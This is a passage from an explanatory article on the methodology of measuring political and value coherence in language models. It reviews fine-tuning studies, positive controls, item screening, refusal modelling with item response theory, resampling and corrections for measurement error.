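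How broad the shift appears depends on which questions are asked. In the opinion polls, the left-trained and right-trained models differed by 0.24 on one set of questions about guns. On six of the 15 sets, including those on privacy, automation and race, they differed by no more than 0.02. A researcher who had used only those six would have found no general shift. The measure can hardly change on questions where Democrats and Republicans give similar answers, so the choice of questions may explain some of these null results.

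The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. By the judge's scores, balanced training moved Gemma further to the right (−0.06) than right-leaning training did (−0.04). On the forced choices, the share of left-leaning answers followed the expected order, at 21% after right-leaning training, 32% after balanced training and 46% after left-leaning training. A study that used only the judge would have had little reason to attribute the rightward shift to the right-leaning content.

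### Values or an adopted role

Even if GPT-4.1 originally had no organised political values, training it on right-leaning economics could change its views on crime. This could happen if it learned to answer as a conservative economist and had already learned what such people usually say about crime. As with simulated respondents, the broad shift would then reflect what the model had learned about which opinions go together in the American public. It wouldn't show that the original model's own views on taxes and crime depended on a common value.

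Several results fit this explanation. Graham and colleagues also trained some models on answers that preferred country music and others on answers that preferred hip-hop and pop. On the opinion polls, these models ended up further apart (−0.058 and +0.076) than those trained on economics. A preference for country music suggests what sort of person is speaking, even though it isn't a reason to oppose gun control.

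The style of the answers also had an effect. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's usual style without changing the content, the average shifts shrank to −0.13 and +0.16. This suggests that the economic positions alone did not cause the shifts.

The researchers asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. The original model chose right 45% of the time, compared with 49% after right-leaning academic training and 36% after left-leaning academic training. Views about taxation don't imply a preference for turning right, so some of the effect may simply come from training that strengthened associations with the words themselves.

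The researchers prompted the original model with five of the training examples and told it to continue with the same perspective on all topics. With left-leaning examples, this produced about three-quarters of the shift that training had caused, so the model could already produce most of that shift without any change to its weights. With right-leaning examples, prompting reproduced most of the shift on economics but almost none of it on other topics. Training must therefore have done more than five examples could, though we can't tell from this whether it changed the model's values or made it play a role more strongly.

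A better test would keep the economic positions the same and change the clues about who holds them. For example, the right-leaning economic answers could come from someone who plainly has left-wing tastes and friends. If the model's answers on crime then stopped moving to the right, the original shift probably came from the type of person the economic answers suggested.

Even if a model has only adopted a role, developers have reason to worry about it, because users will still receive the role's answers. The distinction between a role and the model's own values matters when someone uses retraining to argue that the original model had coherent values.

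### Sports teams and a null result

Narrow training doesn't always produce a recognisable political shift. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples for each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

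He asked nine preregistered questions. The models rated their support for things like gay marriage, immigration and each main party from 0 to 9. Both versions' answers differed from the original model's but mostly resembled each other. For example, both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original did.

If Terry had trained only the Southern version, its increased support for gun rights might have looked like a sign of Southern conservatism. The coastal version shows that something common to both trainings could have caused the increase. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, since the original usually denied having any. They may also have become less coherent, and some of their explanations were nonsense.

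Sports preferences may still have a political effect on the model, and its political views may still be connected. Each issue had only one question, and nobody had shown that these questions measure a model's general outlook. Some questions also left little room for ratings to change. For example, the original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, so the coastal version couldn't show more support.

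The number of questions also limits the differences the study could detect. Suppose wording and chance make the difference between the two versions vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average over nine questions then has a standard error of 0.5, so a real difference of less than about 1 point would be hard to distinguish from zero. On a scale of this length, the gap between the left-trained and right-trained GPT-4.1 models would be about 3.5 points, well above that threshold, but the gap between the two Gemma models would be only about 1.1 points, close to it.

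When answers lose coherence, real differences between versions look even smaller. If half of each version's answers had nothing to do with the question, a 2-point difference in the other half would appear as a 1-point difference overall.

The training may also have failed to suggest a political type. Big Southern cities have many liberal sports fans, so a list of teams could be a poor clue to someone's politics. Terry could check this by asking the retrained models where they come from or what their neighbours are like.

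### Positive controls

A positive control is a test in which the researcher knows that an effect should appear. Terry could train the same model directly on conservative or liberal answers, with the same settings and a similar number of examples, and then ask the same nine questions. The training answers should cover the same outlook without repeating the test questions, or the model could pass by copying.

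If these two versions gave clearly different answers, that would show the questions can detect a political shift, and the null result for sports would be more informative. If they also gave similar answers, the problem would lie in the questions or the training method. The control would also help in judging the size of the sports effect. An effect of 0.2 points is hard to interpret on its own, but it would be clearly small if direct training moved answers to the same questions by 4 points.

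Questions that detect a complete change in a model's politics may still miss a slight one, so one strong control isn't enough. Researchers could repeat the direct training with fewer political examples, mixed with neutral ones, to find the smallest shift the questions reliably detect.

The behavioural studies need similar checks. Han and colleagues came close to such a check when they instructed GPT-4o to hold particular values and then had it rate the Value Portrait replies. For universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction, the score for the instructed value rose the most. But the instruction to value benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 points and security by 1.08. A model's ratings of the replies can therefore be used to detect at least some values.

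Song and colleagues used reply probabilities instead of ratings, so this control doesn't cover their main result. Their closest check was to have models answer as people of a given age, sex, education or political orientation. Values measured with the 40-item questionnaire moved in the same direction as the real differences between groups in 62 of 80 cases, but values measured from reply probabilities did so in 40, the number expected by chance. Either the assigned role didn't affect the models' preferred replies in a human-like way, or the probabilities are too noisy to show it. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could instruct or train a model to hold one value strongly and then check whether the matching replies become more probable.

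## Choosing items and correcting the estimate

Researchers have to choose a set of questions before a positive control can show that the set detects a change in values. If they choose the questions after looking at the correlations, the choice itself can produce the result they meant to test.

### Stating the claim

Researchers should first write down what structure they expect and what will vary. They need many models from different developers to test whether positions on taxes, policing and abortion reflect one outlook that differs between models. Testing whether one model's position on taxes affects its position on policing requires retrained versions of that model rather than other models.

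Lin (2026) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that the evidence a study needs depends on the kind of claim it makes. A researcher who uses a model to code text mainly has to show that it agrees with human coders. One who attributes a psychological pattern to the model also has to show that the items have the expected structure and that scores stay similar across equivalent wordings. Lin also asks researchers to fix the unit of analysis in advance, because repeated runs of one model are not separate respondents.

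### Writing items in both directions

The next step is to write a pool of items much larger than the final questionnaire. Agreement counts towards the trait in half of the items and against it in the other half, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for personality traits, basic values and character strengths in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, with pools four times as long as the established questionnaires.

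Lim and colleagues had 500 simulated respondents answer the new items and the established ones, and kept the new items that correlated best with the established ones for the same trait. Many of these respondents had circumstances that could keep their answers from reflecting their traits. For example, an extravert who already has plenty of friends may not agree with "I like attending social events". They then gave the same items to people, about 77 per survey on average. Based on people's answers, the chosen items ranked in the top 1% of possible selections for personality and the top 13% for values and character strengths.

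Judging new items against an established questionnaire is safer than judging them by their correlations with each other, because researchers can't adjust the questionnaire to suit their results. But the new items will also share the questionnaire's faults. Checking the items with human respondents shows that they work for people, but researchers would still have to show that they measure the same thing in models.

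### Rewording and lack of variation

Items whose answers depend on trivial details should be removed next. In *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), a policy statement passes only if the model takes the same side when the researchers paraphrase it and when they swap the answer labels. Further tests use the statement's negation and its opposite, for which the model should switch sides. The researchers tested 239 statements this way. They also gave 50 of the statements, each with three altered versions, to six students, because people don't answer reworded questions with perfect consistency either.

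Every item should have the same number of versions. An answer that holds in 95% of versions will stay the same across ten independent versions only 60% of the time, so the items with the most paraphrases would look the worst.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, scored items on a continuous measure instead of passing or failing them. They gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, using 30 versions of the instructions that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated

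noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across instructions) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. The table shows six of the ten questions.

| Question | Median ratio | Models above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether abortion is justifiable | 1.38 | 55% |
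| Post-materialism (priority for self-expression over security) | 1.18 | 50% |
| National pride | 1.05 | 64% |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 0.57 | 27% |
| Respect for authority | 0.42 | 33% |
| Autonomy | 0.00 | 25% |

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out items with a ratio above 1 when interpreting a model's position, which would remove a median of four of the ten items per model. This cutoff seems too strict. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a reliability of at least 0.5 for a single answer, about what Ansolabehere estimated for American survey questions on political issues. At a ratio of 1.38, the reliability is at least 0.34, and averaging over 30 versions would raise that to about 0.94 if their errors were independent. The errors aren't fully independent, because ten versions share each tone, but averaging should still help a good deal. Dropping the abortion question would also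 change what the questionnaire covers.

A low ratio can also be misleading. The question about homosexuality had a low ratio partly because four models always gave the highest rating, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer in 25 of the 29 other versions. A model that answered 3 to everything would have a perfect ratio of 0 on every item, so Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a check on reliability, not validity.

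Their results also show why researchers shouldn't casually reword an established item. They first asked about "the role of God" because one model refused to answer the original question about God's importance. That version was the noisiest item, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95 and abortion became the noisiest item.

Researchers also have to drop questions on which all respondents agree. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) compared four models from different developers on a fixed set of test items and found nearly identical value scores. On a second set, which the researchers' system adapted to the models, the scores clearly differed. Adaptive items are useful for finding differences, but they exaggerate how much models differ on ordinary questions. A report should therefore list the items dropped because every respondent gave the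 same answer, and include that answer.

### Refusals and item response theory

Some models refuse to answer the questions that would reveal most about their values. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the question about abortion and the one about homosexuality under all 30 versions of the instructions. If Nguyen and Ahmad had counted those refusals as identical answers, the model would have looked perfectly reliable on both.

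Scoring a refusal as the midpoint of the scale can shrink a measured effect in one model and inflate it in another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far assistants' positions moved with the user's political identity. On abortion, DeepSeek's slope was 1.53 among real answers but 0.36 when refusals counted as the midpoint. On climate, Gemma's slope rose from 0.20 to 0.69, because Gemma mostly refused sceptical users and the midpoint made those refusals look like low scores.

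Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, avoided this by modelling refusals first and answers second. They used item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model. In its standard two-parameter form, the probability that a respondent at position θ gives a particular response to an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

The difficulty β is the position θ where the probability reaches 50%. The discrimination α is how sharply the probability changes around that point. With β = 0 and α = 2, moving θ from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 12% to 88%. With α = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%. Discrimination plays the same role as a loading. If θ follows a standard bell curve, α values of 2 and 0.5 correspond to loadings of roughly 0.76 and 0.28.

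The first stage applies this formula to whether a model refuses to answer. The second stage uses only the answers, which fall on a four-level scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Each step between neighbouring levels has its own difficulty, so the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" can vary from item to item.

Wachter and colleagues wrote statements on 17 economic and social topics and kept 105 after review by eight experts and peers. The models answered in free text, and another model sorted the answers into the four levels or a refusal. To have respondents with known positions, the researchers trained liberal and conservative versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B. An item that can't separate these versions is probably a poor measure of American ideology. The items that separated the six models best were "Everyone should get access to state-funded healthcare"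 and a statement that the free market gives businesses enough incentive to pursue the greater good.

The original ChatGPT 3.5 refused 92.6% of the time and the original Llama 55.0%, compared with 0.4% to 12.6% for the retrained versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested. The refusal finding is clear for these two old models, but ChatGPT's left-right score is based on only about eight answers per run, and those answers may not be typical.

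The effective sample is also much smaller than the number of responses. Each of the six models answered every item 105 times, giving 630 responses per item. If 90% of the variation lies between models, the usual formula for clustered data gives an effective sample size of 630 / (1 + 104 × 0.9), or about seven, which is far too few to estimate 105 discriminations reliably. Lin recommends methods that treat all the runs of one model as a cluster, though these also work poorly with only a few clusters.

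Models trained to be liberal or conservative are useful for choosing items, but researchers shouldn't include them when they estimate coherence. If the two groups differ by two standard deviations on every item, and the items are uncorrelated within each group, any two items will still correlate at 0.50 in the pooled data because the training shifted the answers to both.

### Screens from ability tests

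Truong and colleagues used simpler statistics to find faulty questions in AI benchmarks. One is the item-total correlation, the correlation between answers to an item and respondents' total scores. The total includes the item itself, so even if ten items are unrelated, each will correlate with the total at about 0.32. Researchers should therefore leave the item out of the total when using this statistic on a short questionnaire.

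A second statistic, the scalability score, is the sum of an item's covariances with all the other items, divided by the variation expected from chance. A negative score means that models scoring higher on the item tend to score lower on the others. The third statistic averages an item's tetrachoric correlations with the other items. On a set of school maths problems, the three statistics flagged partly different questions. Truong and colleagues had experts review the 50 questions with the worst tetrachoric averages in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the reviewed questions had real flaws, such as ambiguous wording or a grader that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

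With attitude items, the same statistics can catch items scored in the wrong direction. Wachter and colleagues' published scoring code treats 53 of their 105 items as left-leaning, so the set is well balanced. But those 53 include the statement that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful, and the code treats support for government measures to equalise economic opportunity as right-leaning. Both look like errors, and both items would probably correlate negatively with the rest of the set.

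Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models add little independent information. Their method assumes that the questions measure one ability, and they note that good questions can correlate negatively when they measure several abilities. This is a serious limitation for a study of coherence, which usually tests whether there is one dimension. The statistics also don't show whether the questions cover the subject properly.

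Suppose a questionnaire has eight tax items and two abortion items, the two attitudes are unrelated, and items on the same topic correlate at 0.55. Each tax item correlates at 0.67 with the total of the other nine, and each abortion item at only 0.09. Someone who discards items with low correlations will remove both abortion items, even though nothing is wrong with them, and the mean inter-item correlation will rise from 0.35 to 0.55. Researchers should instead reread an item with a low correlation and check its scoring, and remove it only if they find a fault.

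### Selecting on the outcome

The main objection to all this screening is that keeping items because they correlate guarantees a high average correlation. If 30 models answer 40 unrelated items, about one of the 780 pairs will correlate at more than 0.56 in absolute value by chance. If a researcher keeps the eight items from the same 40 that load most strongly on the first component, flipping their signs where necessary, a rough calculation gives those eight a mean correlation of about 0.2 and an alpha of nearly 0.7.

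Discarding respondents can have the same effect. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) screened six models before its main analysis, partly by requiring an alpha of at least 0.70, and dropped Gemma-3-4B for inconsistent answers on one subscale and almost no variation on another. This screening was defensible because the researchers treated alpha only as a sign that the items moved together. They warned that a two-item scale can have a perfect alpha just because a model gives both items nearly identical answers. But a study meant to measure coherence would be selecting for the property it was measuring if it dropped the incoherent models.

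Choosing items with half of the models and measuring coherence in the other half solves the problem of chance, as it does when researchers choose the signs of items. Accidental correlations in the first half should average out to zero in the second. All the models from one developer should go in the same half, because a model closely related to one used for selection isn't an independent respondent. With 50 or 60 models, each half is small, so it helps to repeat the split many times and average the results.

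Testing new respondents can't correct for a set of items that doesn't represent the subject. In the taxes and abortion example, a second group of models would confirm the mean of 0.55, because answers to the eight tax items really are correlated. Sets full of paraphrases or party slogans would pass the same test. If the claim is about a general outlook, the researcher also needs held-out items.

Before any screening, researchers should hold out a random half of the items on each issue. They can check these items for refusals and unstable wording but must not remove any for correlating poorly. They then calculate a score from the chosen items and test how well it predicts held-out respondents' answers to the held-out items. In the example, the score would predict answers to the held-out tax items but not the abortion items, which is the correct result.

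### Reporting the matrix and resampling the items

A report should include the whole table of correlations, with the items grouped by issue, so that readers can see whether a few strongly correlated pairs produce the average. It should also give the variance of each item because, as *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) points out, alpha can be high even when a model's answers vary far less than people's do.

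Item resampling shows how much the estimate depends on the particular questions. The researcher repeatedly draws half of the items, recalculates the estimate and reports the range. For example, three sets of eight items can have the same mean correlation of 0.24 but different ranges. If every pair correlates at 0.24, any four items will give 0.24. If four of the items load 0.8 on a common factor and the other four load 0.2, the estimate ranges from 0.04 to 0.64. If four items are on one topic and four are on an unrelated topic, it ranges from 0.18 to 0.55.

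These draws should be without replacement. The ordinary bootstrap can draw the same item twice, which would pair the item with itself and count that correlation as 1. For eight items with a mean correlation of 0.16, this alone would raise the average estimate to about 0.27.

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave 14 versions of Llama and Qwen the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and had the models predict the students' answers to six others. The models seemed to exaggerate the links between traits more on scales specific to particular cultures than on scales that work similarly everywhere. But the culture-specific group contained only three pairs of scales. Leaving out the pair that joined peace of mind with an independent view of the self changed the result by 1.71 on average, compared with 0.45 and 0.12 for the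 other two pairs. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the finding as exploratory.

### What counts as error

After these steps, a researcher may want to use the attenuation formula to correct the correlations for random error. The formula requires a figure for reliability, and it isn't obvious what reliability means for a model. A model that always gives its most probable answer will repeat itself exactly, so its reliability across repeated runs is 1 and the formula leaves the correlations unchanged. For this reason, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) left some randomness in the answers and ran its 62 items four times in each of three languages.

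Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured reliability with simulated people by giving the model each description several times in independent calls. High reliability in this case means only that the descriptions produce stable differences.

Rewording a question usually gives more information about its reliability than repeating it verbatim. Suppose that, across a group of models, answers on taxes and abortion correlate at 0.30. The corrected correlation is still 0.30 if identical answers on repetition count as perfect reliability, but it rises to 0.60 if reliability is measured by rewording each item and the versions correlate at 0.5. As with the happiness ladder, the right measure of reliability depends on what the measurement is for.

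### Correcting only the human side

Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations but not the models' because, they argued, a model has no comparable measurement error for each student it imitates. Without some correction, a model that only left out human carelessness would seem to exaggerate the links between traits. They calculated a slope for each model, which is 1 if the model's correlations are as large as people's and above 1 if the model's are larger. The table gives the corrected slopes for the models with at least 7 billion parameters.

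| Scores compared | Pairs | Range of slopes | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 | 0.79 |
| 12 subscales with alpha of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 | 0.92 |
| 9 subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 | 1.30 |
| 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 | 1.26 |

The models' correlations are stronger than the human ones in the last two rows and, on average, weaker in the first three. Hsu and colleagues favour the higher figures. They argue that the alphas of four subscales out of the 16, which have only two items each and alphas between 0.30 and 0.60, are too low and make the correction too large. For example, a human correlation of 0.25 between scales with alphas of 0.30 and 0.60 becomes 0.59 after correction.

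This explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. The mean slope is still 0.94 among the nine subscales with alphas of at least 0.70, a level most researchers would accept. It rises above 1 only in the row with ten pairs and the row for whole questionnaires. The second of these rows is problematic because one of the questionnaires combines ten items on five separate personality traits into a single score. The evidence that these models exaggerate human correlations is therefore weaker after correction than the range of 1.19 to 1.39 suggests.

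### Systematic errors

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in two measures are unrelated. If the measures share a bias, the correction inflates the correlation caused by that bias, which can look like a relationship between the underlying values. Suppose attitudes to taxes and abortion are unrelated, and the variance in each answer is 30% attitude, 20% a general habit of agreeing and 50% noise. If agreement is the left-wing answer to both items, the habit alone will make them correlate at 0.20. The habit is as stable as the attitude, so repeating the questions gives a reliability of 0.50. The corrected correlation is therefore 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40, although the true correlation between the attitudes is zero.

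Researchers can cancel out this bias by using items written in both directions. They can score the two kinds separately, as Meyer and colleagues did wherever a scale had at least two items of each kind, and then correlate tax scores with abortion scores in every combination. In the example, items with the same direction correlate at +0.20 and items with opposite directions at −0.20, so the average correlation is zero and there is nothing left to correct for noise. A preference for desirable answers would remain. Researchers should remove whatever bias they can before correcting for noise, and report the uncorrected correlations beside the corrected ones.
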